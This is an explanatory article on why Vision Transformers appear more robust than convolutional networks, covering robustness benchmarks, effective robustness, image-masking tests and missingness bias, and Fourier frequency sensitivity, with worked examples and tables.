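# Explaining robustness gains in image classifiers: masking, frequency spectrum, loss landscape and attention distance

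## Robustness tests and what it means to explain a gain

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually train and test classifiers on ImageNet, whose standard version holds about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They report top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-ranked label is correct. Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy on unaltered test images. Accuracy drops when the pictures are noisy or blurred, when they are drawings instead of photographs, or when an attacker has altered them to cause errors. Some classifiers lose far less accuracy than others and are called more robust.

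Typically, a team finds that one model beats another on damaged images, measures another property that differs between them, and attributes the robustness gain to that property. Judging such an attribution requires some knowledge of how the models work and what the robustness tests measure.

### Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers

A convolutional network (CNN) applies small learned filters at every position in the image. A filter might cover 3 by 3 pixels and respond to an edge. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones, so the region of the image that can influence a unit grows with depth. ResNet-50, with about 25.6 million learned parameters, is the usual reference model. Big Transfer (BiT) is a family of scaled-up ResNets with different normalisation layers, and most versions are trained on much larger image collections.

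*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which drops most of the built-in preference for local patterns. A ViT cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. A 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives $224^2/16^2 = 196$ patches, in a 14 by 14 grid. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, with the 3 for the colour channels. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also has one extra vector that belongs to no patch, called the class token, and makes its prediction from that token's state after the last layer.

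The vectors then exchange information through attention. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$. An attention head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to produce queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{Softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query vector. Row $i$ of $QK^\top$ holds one score for every patch, namely the dot product of patch $i$'s query with that patch's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one: with only three patches and scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first patch would get a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. The head's output for patch $i$ is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. A layer runs several heads in parallel and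 combines their outputs.

In a ViT, a patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas in a CNN that information has to travel through many layers. But when Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, the models were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They caught up only after pre-training, a first round of training on 14 million to 300 million images before fine-tuning on the target task. Strong ViTs have therefore often been pre-trained on a large dataset, which complicates any comparison with an ordinary CNN.

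The letter in a ViT model's name gives the model size, and the number gives the patch size in pixels. ViT L-16 is the "Large" version, with 24 layers, 16 heads per layer, about 305 million parameters and 16-pixel patches. ViT B-32 is the "Base" version, with 12 layers and 32-pixel patches.

### What the robustness tests count

ImageNet-C measures robustness to ordinary image damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 algorithmic corruptions to them, from Gaussian noise and motion blur to fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. For model $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error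 is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}.$$

In a hypothetical case, a model errs on 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of images at the five severities, and AlexNet errs on 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The model's corruption error is then 250/350, or about 71%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, and lower is better. It is an average ratio, though people often misread it as an error rate, so it can exceed 100%. SqueezeNet, a compact CNN, scored 104.4%.

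Such an average also hides large differences between types of corruption. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 includes corruption errors of 57 for brightness changes and 89 for frosted-glass blur.

ImageNet-A is a set of real, unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes and removed every image that either of two ResNet-50 classifiers labelled correctly, or for which either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained, and after further thinning the team picked 80 by hand. The finished set has 7,500 images, and the team estimates human accuracy on it at about 90%. ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A by construction, so its score there is a poor baseline for comparison.

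ImageNet-R tests whether a classifier can recognise an object when its surface appearance is unusual. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) gathered 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and line drawings. ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same classes.

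Adversarial robustness is a different quantity. ImageNet-C asks how a model does on average under damage that takes no account of the model, while an adversarial test looks for the worst change within a limit, tailored to the model under attack. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

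Here $J$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the true label $y$ a low probability, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which stay fixed. At each step, the attacker changes every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that would raise the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the image back into the permitted region around the original $x$. In the common $\ell_\infty$ version, no pixel value may differ from the original by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The attacker repeats this many times, often from several random starting points.

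A perturbation budget has to be interpreted relative to the range of pixel values. An $\epsilon$ of 0.002 on pixel values that run from −1 to 1 is roughly a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. PGD also gives only an upper bound on adversarial robustness, because the errors it finds are real but a better attack might find more.

### Why clean accuracy has to come out of the comparison

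Models with higher clean accuracy usually score higher on shifted data too, because most shifts change only part of how an image looks and leave the recognition task the same. A classifier that can tell a lighthouse from a water tower in clear weather keeps some of that ability in fog, so it has an advantage over one that can't tell them apart even in clear weather.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. One of these was ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Across 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$ to two decimals). It was nearly as predictive for ObjectNet, a set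 of objects in varied scenes ($r^2 = 0.95$).

A raw comparison on shifted data can therefore reward the wrong model. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model $f_a$ that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and a model $f_b$ that falls from 90% to 76%. Model $f_b$ wins on the shifted test by one point, yet it has lost 14 points where $f_a$ lost five. To separate the two effects they fit a baseline $\beta$, the shifted accuracy that a standard model with a given clean accuracy would be expected to reach. They fit it as a straight line after converting both accuracies $p$ to the logit scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Effective robustness is whatever remains:

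$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

with $\mathrm{acc}_1$ the clean and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ the shifted accuracy. If the baseline predicted, say, 70% for $f_a$ and 81% for $f_b$, their effective robustness would be +5 and −5 points.

A positive $\rho$ does not guarantee a useful model. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. Adversarial training (training on adversarially perturbed images) shows why both measures are necessary. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning that their shifted accuracy was higher than the baseline predicted from their standard accuracy. But their standard accuracy was much lower, and the ResNet-50 versions averaged 8.5 points lower accuracy on the shifted frames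 than the same networks without adversarial training.

The straight line does not hold on ImageNet-A, where the plot bends at ResNet-50's clean accuracy, as expected from how the set was filtered. Models below that accuracy score near chance, and above it each additional point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A small advantage in clean accuracy can therefore look like a large robustness gain. Robustness also depends on the kind of shift. In the same testbed, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ($r = 0.24$), and for adversarial attacks the correlation was about zero ($r = -0.05$). Synthetic training does sometimes improve robustness to real shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2% by using two kinds of artificial image distortion during training,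 while error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%.

Taori and colleagues also concluded that switching architecture brought little robustness beyond what the change in clean accuracy predicted. Their standard models, which ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, were all CNNs. The claim that ViTs are more robust means that ViTs, unlike these CNNs, are more robust than their clean accuracy predicts.

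### The comparison by Paul and Chen

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, made that claim and tried to explain it. They compared publicly available ViT and BiT models on six robustness datasets, with ResNet-50 as the baseline. The headline ImageNet-C figures are these:

| Model | Parameters | Training images before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
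| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | standard ImageNet only | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| BiT m-r101x3 | 388 million | ImageNet-21k (14 million) | 84.7% | 58.27 |
| ViT L-16 | 305 million | ImageNet-21k (14 million) | 85.15% | 45.45 |

The ResNet-50 figures are those Hendrycks and Dietterich published two years earlier. Paul and Chen also list the error rates before dividing them by AlexNet's. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, these rates are about 46% for BiT and 36% for ViT, so the gap of 13 mCE points means that ViT classifies roughly ten more images in every hundred correctly.

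The two differences in the table are not equally reliable. ResNet-50 is smaller, less accurate on clean images and trained on a fraction of the data, and any of these might account for its higher mCE. BiT m-r101x3 is a much better match for ViT L-16, since both had ImageNet-21k pre-training and their clean accuracies are nearly equal. But Paul and Chen took those accuracies from the papers that introduced the models. When they ran both models on 1,000 unaltered validation images, ViT scored 83% and BiT 79%. They also acknowledge that the training recipes differed. The ViTs were trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the optimiser Adam, while the BiTs were trained without dropout, using plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Paul and Chen did not calculate effective robustness for either model.

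The advantage of ViTs over BiTs also varies with the type of corruption. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, ViT B-16 classified 23.3% of images correctly, while the smallest BiT classified 26.3% correctly with less than a third of the parameters. ViT L-16 beat BiT m-r101x3 on the same noise, 39.1% to 36.3%, but its lead was much larger on glass blur, 36.3% to 16.3%. An explanation of ViTs' robustness has to account for this variation as well as the average advantage.

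To explain the gap, Paul and Chen ran six experiments:

- They compared a plain ResNet-50 with CNNs that contain some form of attention, and with a small ViT, on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a test of anomaly detection.
- They compared versions of ViT B-16 with different pre-training datasets on the same three tests.
- They hid randomly placed squares covering 5 to 50% of each image and recorded the accuracy of ViT L-16 and BiT m-r101x3.
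- They added wave patterns of varying spatial frequency to 1,000 images, one pattern at a time, and recorded the error rate for each.
- They generated small adversarial perturbations against a ResNet-50, a BiT and a ViT, and broke each perturbation down into its low and high spatial frequencies.
- They ran PGD with a budget of 0.002 on 100 images that both ViT L-16 and BiT m-r101x3 classified correctly, and tracked how quickly the loss rose.

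Later work is more guarded about whether ViTs are more robust than CNNs. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of transformer failure modes, write that early claims of ViT robustness often rested on unfair comparisons of large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs. On their reading of the literature, ViTs often do better on natural corruptions but are as vulnerable as CNNs to adversarial attack, and CNNs equal or beat them under PGD when capacity and training are matched. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still finds ViTs generally more robust, though the best CNNs are comparable. Among CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ViTs substantially outperform ResNets trained on the same dataset, in both clean accuracy and robustness.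 Differences in training data therefore cannot explain that robustness gap, but the ViTs' higher clean accuracy still might.

### Three strengths of claim

Even if the robustness gap is real, "ViTs are more robust because of property $Z$" can mean three quite different things, and evidence for the weakest reading does little to support the strongest.

The weakest claim is about a property, namely that one model has more of $Z$ than another. For example, it might tolerate hidden image regions better or react less to high frequencies. Supporting this claim takes only a careful measurement, using the same images and settings for both models and a sample large enough that the difference is not noise. The tool must also measure the property it is named after, which is often harder to ensure.

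A tracking claim is the stronger claim that $Z$ rises and falls with robustness across models. Comparing two models cannot support it, because two points always lie on a line. Any property that differs between a robust and a fragile model will therefore appear to track robustness perfectly, even if it is irrelevant. The evidence has to come from many models, preferably of several architectures, and has to use effective robustness instead of raw accuracy.

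Even a strong correlation between a property and robustness across many models may come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both, such as pre-training data. If a larger pre-training set makes models both less sensitive to high frequencies and more accurate on corrupted images, the two will be correlated across models with pre-training sets of different sizes. Reducing the sensitivity by some other means might still not improve accuracy.

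On the strongest reading, $Z$ causes the gain, so changing $Z$ alone changes robustness. To test this, a researcher has to change $Z$ while holding the data, the training recipe and the clean accuracy fixed, then repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Taori and colleagues report a correlation that was not causal. Robustness to brightness changes and to Gaussian blur correlated better than most synthetic measures with robustness to newly collected datasets, but models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

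Changing one property of a network alone is difficult, because most ways of doing so also change its clean accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) altered the structure of a ViT's attention in graded doses and compared each run with a run from the same random seed. It measured structure by how redundant the rows of the attention matrix are, where a row is the set of weights that one patch gives to all the others. At matched accuracy, effective robustness did not follow the change in structure. The claim that this structure causes robustness therefore failed over the range tested. A larger change might still have an effect, because the largest dose covered only half the gap in structure between the study's distilled and fine-tuned models.

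## Hiding parts of the image

Paul and Chen suspected that ViTs owe their robustness to attention, which might let a model recognise a dog even when something covers its head. They tested this with image masking, hiding or removing parts of an image to see how accuracy falls. Image masking is unrelated to gradient masking, in which a model seems to resist attack only because its gradients are useless to the attacker.

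### How a masking test works

The researcher chooses which region to hide, how much of the image it covers, and what to replace the hidden pixels with, such as black, grey, random noise or the dataset's average colour. The model then classifies the altered images with its weights fixed. Repeating this with larger masks gives a curve of accuracy against the share of the image hidden. If accuracy falls slowly, the model tolerates masking well.

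There are several ways to choose and hide the region:

- Cutout places squares at random positions. It began as a training technique, and Paul and Chen turned it into a test.
- Random patch masking divides the image into a grid and blanks out a random selection of cells.
- Salient masking picks the cells by importance, so that the mask covers mainly the object or mainly the background.
- Token dropping works only for ViTs. It deletes the vectors of the chosen patches after the model has added their positions, and the remaining layers run on a shorter list. Nothing takes the place of the missing patches, so there is no fill.

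As with other robustness tests, the comparison has to allow for differences in clean accuracy. One remedy is to divide the loss of accuracy by the starting accuracy. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) defines the relative drop as

$$\mathrm{OccDrop} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{full}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{occl}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{full}}},$$

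where $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{full}}$ is accuracy on whole inputs and $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{occl}}$ accuracy on masked ones. Under extreme masking even this ratio stops being useful. The researchers removed most of the patches from each video clip, and on the UCF101 video dataset all their models then did so badly, and varied so much between runs, that they left those results out.

### The Cutout test on 1,000 images

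Paul and Chen compared BiT m-r101x3 and ViT L-16 on 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, hiding part of each image with Cutout. They do not state what they filled the hidden area with, though later work shows that this choice matters a good deal.

| Share hidden | BiT accuracy | ViT accuracy | Gap in points | Clean accuracy kept, BiT | Clean accuracy kept, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
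| 0% | 79% | 83% | 4.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 76% | 82.3% | 6.3 | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 75% | 81.4% | 6.4 | 95% | 98% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 77.9% | 5.5 | 92% | 94% |
| 50% | 52% | 60.4% | 8.4 | 66% | 73% |

ViT was more accurate than BiT at every masking level, but it was already 4 points ahead on the unmasked images. With half of each image hidden, its lead was 8.4 points, so masking widened the gap by 4.4 points. BiT's accuracy fell by 27 points from 79%, keeping about 66% of its clean value, while ViT's fell by 22.6 points from 83%, keeping about 73%.

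ViT's lead did not grow steadily as more of the image was hidden. On the logit scale that Taori and colleagues use for their baseline, the lead was 0.26 with no mask, 0.38 with 5% hidden, 0.30 with 20% hidden and 0.34 with 50% hidden. If a ViT's main advantage were piecing an object together from what remains, we would expect the lead to grow as more of the object is hidden.

With only 1,000 images, some of these differences could also be chance. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

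$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 1.6 points for BiT's 52% and 1.5 points for ViT's 60.4%. If the two models' errors were independent, the 8.4-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95% margin of about ±4.3, so ViT's lead at half masked is probably real. The extra 4.4 points are less secure. Their margin has to include the uncertainty in the clean gap as well, which brings it to about ±5.5. Both margins are probably too wide, because the models classified the same images and tend to fail on the same hard ones. A tighter estimate would need the number of images that only one of the models got right, which Paul and Chen do not report.

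A bigger concern is that BiT's clean score here is 79%, well below its published 84.7%. At the published accuracy, the standard error for a random sample of 1,000 images is about 1.1 points, so BiT's score is about five standard errors too low. ViT's score is within two standard errors of its published figure. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and something in the set-up, perhaps the size or cropping of the images, may have put BiT at a disadvantage before any masking.

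Paul and Chen's experiment supports only the claim that ViT L-16 tolerates masks somewhat better than BiT m-r101x3. They suggest that attention may be the main reason, because the ViT has fewer layers. Having fewer layers rules out greater depth as the explanation, but the two models also differ in training recipe and in other parts of their design, and the experiment varied none of these separately.

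### Scattered patches and the patch grid

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, found a far larger difference between ViTs and CNNs. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, the same grid that many ViTs use. They then set the pixels of randomly chosen patches to zero and averaged the results over five runs. Several of their ViTs were DeiT models, trained only on ImageNet with heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). With half the patches blanked out, DeiT-S classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, classified only 0.1% correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B still had 37% accuracy with 90% of the patches blanked out.

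Swin, a transformer that averages all its patch vectors instead of using a class token, also beat ResNet-50 by a wide margin, so the result was not limited to DeiT. RegNetY, a stronger family of CNNs, did somewhat better than ResNet-50, but even the small DeiT-T outperformed all three RegNetY models tested.

Naseer and colleagues made salient masks from the attention map of DINO, a self-supervised ViT whose attention tends to concentrate on the main object. DeiT-B scored 81.7% on whole images, 75.5% with a random half of the patches hidden, and roughly 70% when the mask targeted half of the foreground information or half of the background information. The foreground and background halves are shares of DINO's attention, not of the image's area. Half of the foreground information may lie in only a tenth of the pixels, so the horizontal axes of salient-masking and random-masking curves show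 different quantities.

BiT is also a CNN, yet it scored 52% in Paul and Chen's test with half the image hidden. Its size and pre-training may help, but the shape of the mask probably matters too. In a 224×224-pixel image, a square covering half the area has sides of about 158 pixels, so it adds about 630 pixels of artificial edge, and it leaves a connected region untouched. Blanking out 98 of the 196 patches at random covers the same area but adds, on average, about 2,900 pixels of artificial edge, spread over the whole image. A CNN's filters respond to these edges as they do to the edges of the object.

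Patch masks can also favour ViTs for a reason that has little to do with attention. When the mask's cells line up with the model's patches, each patch is either fully hidden or fully intact, so half of the ViT's inputs are the same as for the full image. If the mask moves eight pixels to the right and eight down, a typical patch overlaps four mask cells. The chance that all four are visible is only about one in sixteen, so nearly every patch contains some of the fill.

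Naseer and colleagues tested for this effect by shifting the masks, changing the cell size and hiding individual pixels. ViTs did much better when the cell size was a multiple of their patch size. When the masks were not aligned with the patches, most ViTs kept their advantage over ResNet-50, though the accuracy of ViT-L fell significantly. Hiding half of the individual pixels generally lowered accuracy more than hiding half of the patches, but the ViTs again stayed ahead. Alignment therefore explains only part of their advantage. The gap narrowed considerably when the cells were 56 pixels wide. Naseer and colleagues think that blocks of this size often hide the whole object, so that no model could recognize it.

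### When the mask itself causes the error

Naseer and colleagues also shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-pixel square. Shrinking loses fine detail and makes the object smaller, but hides no part of the picture. DeiT-S still scored 62.9% on average, while ResNet-50, a CNN, scored 5.4%. Missing objects cannot explain such a low score, which suggests that the black area itself impairs the CNN.

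*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem missingness bias, which occurs when a model makes errors because of the fill rather than what it covers. A photograph with a grey or black square in it is unfamiliar to a model trained on ordinary photographs. A fall in accuracy therefore combines the loss of useful evidence with the model's reaction to the fill, and the curve does not separate them.

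To measure the bias, Jain and colleagues removed 16-pixel patches from 10,000 validation images, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes that look like the masking pattern, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. They also used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to measure how closely each changed prediction was related to the original. With a quarter of the image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were already largely irrelevant to the picture. ViT-S kept its original prediction far longer, and when it did change, the new prediction was usually related to the original.

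This experiment changed both the architecture and the way of removing patches. But the team also tested ViT-S on blacked-out images and found much less bias than in ResNet-50, though more than with dropped tokens. Both models were trained with the same basic augmentation, random cropping and flipping, so DeiT's heavy augmentation cannot be the whole reason ViTs tolerate black patches better. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence for an architectural difference than the one between DeiT-S and ResNet-50.

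Other fills do not remove the bias. Jain and colleagues got similar results for ResNet-50 with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour for every pixel. Blurring the region reduced the bias, but a blurred region still reveals some of its content. Very large patches also reduced the bias, which may be another reason the gap between ViTs and CNNs narrowed with Naseer and colleagues' 56-pixel cells.

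The colour used to hide part of an image affects CNNs and ViTs differently. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, laid identical stripes in different colours across the objects in 80 ImageNet photographs. The older CNNs (ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet) did worst with black stripes and best with stripes in a colour taken from the surrounding scene. ViT and MaxViT, a transformer that also uses convolution, did slightly worse with scene colours than with black, while Swin behaved like the CNNs. Each image is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the small differences among transformers may be noise. The CNN pattern is more credible because it appeared with horizontal, vertical and diagonal stripes. It implies that black masks make CNNs look worse relative to ViTs than more natural colours would.

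ViTs that tolerate black patches do not necessarily tolerate other kinds of damage. In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) filled a small number of patches, for example 10%, with random noise and found severe drops in accuracy and large disturbances in the attention layers. By comparison, DeiT-B lost only about six points of accuracy when half of the patches were black. One plausible reason is that black patches are featureless and identical, so attention can easily discount them, whereas noisy patches differ from one another and may attract attention.

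*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls missingness bias "superficial" because a linear correction to a model's logits, the class scores that go into the softmax, was enough to mitigate it. A CNN that predicts "crossword puzzle" might therefore still hold much of the information needed for the right prediction. But the paper also notes that nobody knows how the bias varies with architecture, so it is unclear how much of the gap between CNNs and ViTs such a correction would close.

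### Dropping patches and training with masks

One way around the problem is to remove patches without replacing them. A ViT allows this because its layers accept any number of patch vectors, and each remaining vector keeps its position information. A CNN cannot skip missing patches as easily because its filters slide over a complete rectangle. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) propose layer masking, which applies the mask to the activations inside the network so that the CNN processes only the visible input. They found that it greatly reduced missingness bias.

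Balasubramanian and Feizi also show that the shape of a mask can reveal the class, even when the masked region is removed cleanly. A mask that follows the outline of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which a model may identify the bird. This matters most for salient masks, whose shape depends on the object.

Another solution is to train the model on masked images. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half the patches removed from each training image, again blacking out patches for the CNN and dropping tokens for the ViT. The new ResNet-50 kept its predictions much better under masking than the standard one, while the new ViT-S behaved almost like the old one. Much of the standard ResNet-50's trouble with masks was therefore fixable by training rather than an inherent limit of convolution.

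Training with masks removes the bias by making the fill familiar, but it also gives the model practice in recognising objects from fragments, which is the ability the test should measure. It also produces a different network. If the standard ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-C, the masking curve of a retrained copy does not describe the model that got that score.

What a model learns from masks also depends on the fill. King and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a small ViT on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset of 64-pixel images, and tested them with patches in colours taken from each image:

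| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, coloured patches | ViT, clean | ViT, coloured patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 65.52% | 61.57% | 42.48% | 38.95% |
| Black Cutout | 66.56% | 62.30% | 41.73% | 38.53% |
| Coloured Cutout | 66.85% | 65.7% | 41.76% | 41.27% |

Training with black squares barely helped either model with coloured patches, but training with coloured squares nearly closed the gap to clean accuracy for both. The models had mostly learned to cope with a particular fill. Without mask training, the ViT lost fewer percentage points than the ResNet (3.5 against 4.0) but kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy (92% against 94%), so which model tolerated the patches better depends on the measure.

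Training can change masking tolerance even when the architecture stays the same. *MixPro* (2023) describes training a ViT on images assembled from masked pieces of other images. A DeiT-S trained this way outperformed the ordinary DeiT-S at every level of patch masking. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) reports that transformer-based CLIP models are more robust to occlusion than other CLIP models, but also concludes that the training method affects this robustness.

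Self-supervised models, which learn without labels before fine-tuning, vary widely too. *Growing to See* (2026) examines methods that enlarge a network during pre-training. Some of its models are masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches. With only the target object visible, the same ViT-H architecture scored 42.12% after ordinary pre-training, 48.12% after a growing method called Stacking and 32.77% after another called MIDAS. Clean accuracy does not explain this 15-point spread, because it was only slightly lower with Stacking than with ordinary pre-training, and only 1.16 points lower with MIDAS. All three models use attention, so attention alone does not determine how well a model copes with missing parts of an image.

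Tolerance of masks also doesn't guarantee tolerance of other damage. In Naseer and colleagues' tests, DeiT-T handled missing patches far better than the RegNetY CNNs, but its mCE on ImageNet-C was 71.1, not far below ResNet-50's 76.7. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image, reached 65.3 without any attention layers. These mCE figures do not adjust for clean accuracy, but they show that a CNN can be more robust to corruption than a ViT that tolerates missing patches well.

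## Which frequencies disturb the classifier

A mask destroys only part of an image, but noise, blur and fog change nearly every pixel, so researchers sort these corruptions by spatial frequency, meaning how fast brightness varies across the image. Smooth shading is low frequency, while fine texture and pixel noise are high frequency. One of Paul and Chen's explanations for the robustness of ViTs is that waves added to an image, including high-frequency ones, disturb ViTs less than a ResNet.

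### An image as a sum of waves

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For an image $X$ with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the wave that completes $u$ cycles from top to bottom and $v$ cycles from left to right has the coefficient

$$F_{u,v} = \sum_{x=0}^{H-1}\sum_{y=0}^{W-1} X_{x,y}\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ux}{H}+\frac{vy}{W}\right)}.$$

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the position of the crests.

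In an image of two by two pixels, the exponential is always +1 or −1, and the sums are easy to do by hand. Take the brightness values

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}9&5\\7&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The four coefficients are:

- $F_{0,0} = 9+5+7+3 = 24$, for overall brightness
- $F_{0,1} = 9-5+7-3 = 8$, for the left column against the right
- $F_{1,0} = 9+5-7-3 = 4$, for the top row against the bottom
- $F_{1,1} = 9-5-7+3 = 0$, for a checkerboard.

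Dividing by the number of pixels gives 6, 2, 1 and 0. The top left pixel is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 and the bottom right is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so the transform loses no information. To filter the image, we set some coefficients to zero and reverse the transform. Without the left-right coefficient, the top row becomes 7 and 7 and the bottom row 5 and 5.

The squared magnitude of a coefficient is its energy. Here $F_{0,0}$, which records only average brightness, has 576 of the 656 units of energy, or 88%. In photographs, low frequencies also hold most of the remaining energy. The highest-frequency wave across an image 224 pixels wide has 112 cycles, so neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. Plots of the coefficients usually put zero frequency in the centre and the highest frequencies at the edges and corners.

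### How to make a Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows how often a classifier errs when someone adds a single wave to its test images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$ and build the matching wave $U_{i,j}$. Its transform is zero everywhere except at $(i,j)$ and the mirror-image point on the other side of the centre, because a wave made of real pixel values needs both.
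2. Scale the wave to unit norm, so that its squared pixel values add up to one.
3. Multiply it by a chosen strength $v$ and a random sign $r$, and add it to each test image: $\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$. In colour images, perturb each channel independently.
4. Classify the altered images and write the error rate in cell $(i,j)$.
5. Repeat for every frequency.

A full map for 224-pixel images needs about 25,000 different waves, so even 1,000 test images mean some 25 million classifications.

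The map depends strongly on the wave's strength, $v$. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used 15.7 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread over 224 by 224 pixels, that is a typical change of 15.7/224, or 0.07, per pixel, which is about 18 steps of an 8-bit image. Some waves of this strength pushed accuracy below 30%. At a strength of 40, the error was at least 95% over a large area around the centre of the map, so the map could no longer distinguish those frequencies. With a very weak wave, every cell would show the clean error. Two models' maps are comparable only at the same strength and pixel scale, and each map has to be read against that model's clean error.

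*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures sensitivity with less computation than a heat map requires. It takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the image and applies the Fourier transform to it. The result shows how strongly the model reacts to a tiny wave of each frequency. The paper finds that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, while the waves used to make a heat map are often large enough to see.

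### Adding a band and removing a band

A band-pass test removes frequencies from an image instead of adding them, then measures how well the model classifies what is left. A low-pass filter keeps only the coefficients inside a square around zero frequency, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues trained and tested models on severely filtered ImageNet images. Accuracy stayed above 30% on low-pass images that looked like blobs of colour, and reached about 50% on high-pass images whose content people could barely see. Both bands therefore contain information useful for classification. But since these models were trained on filtered images, the experiment does not show which band a model trained on unfiltered images uses.

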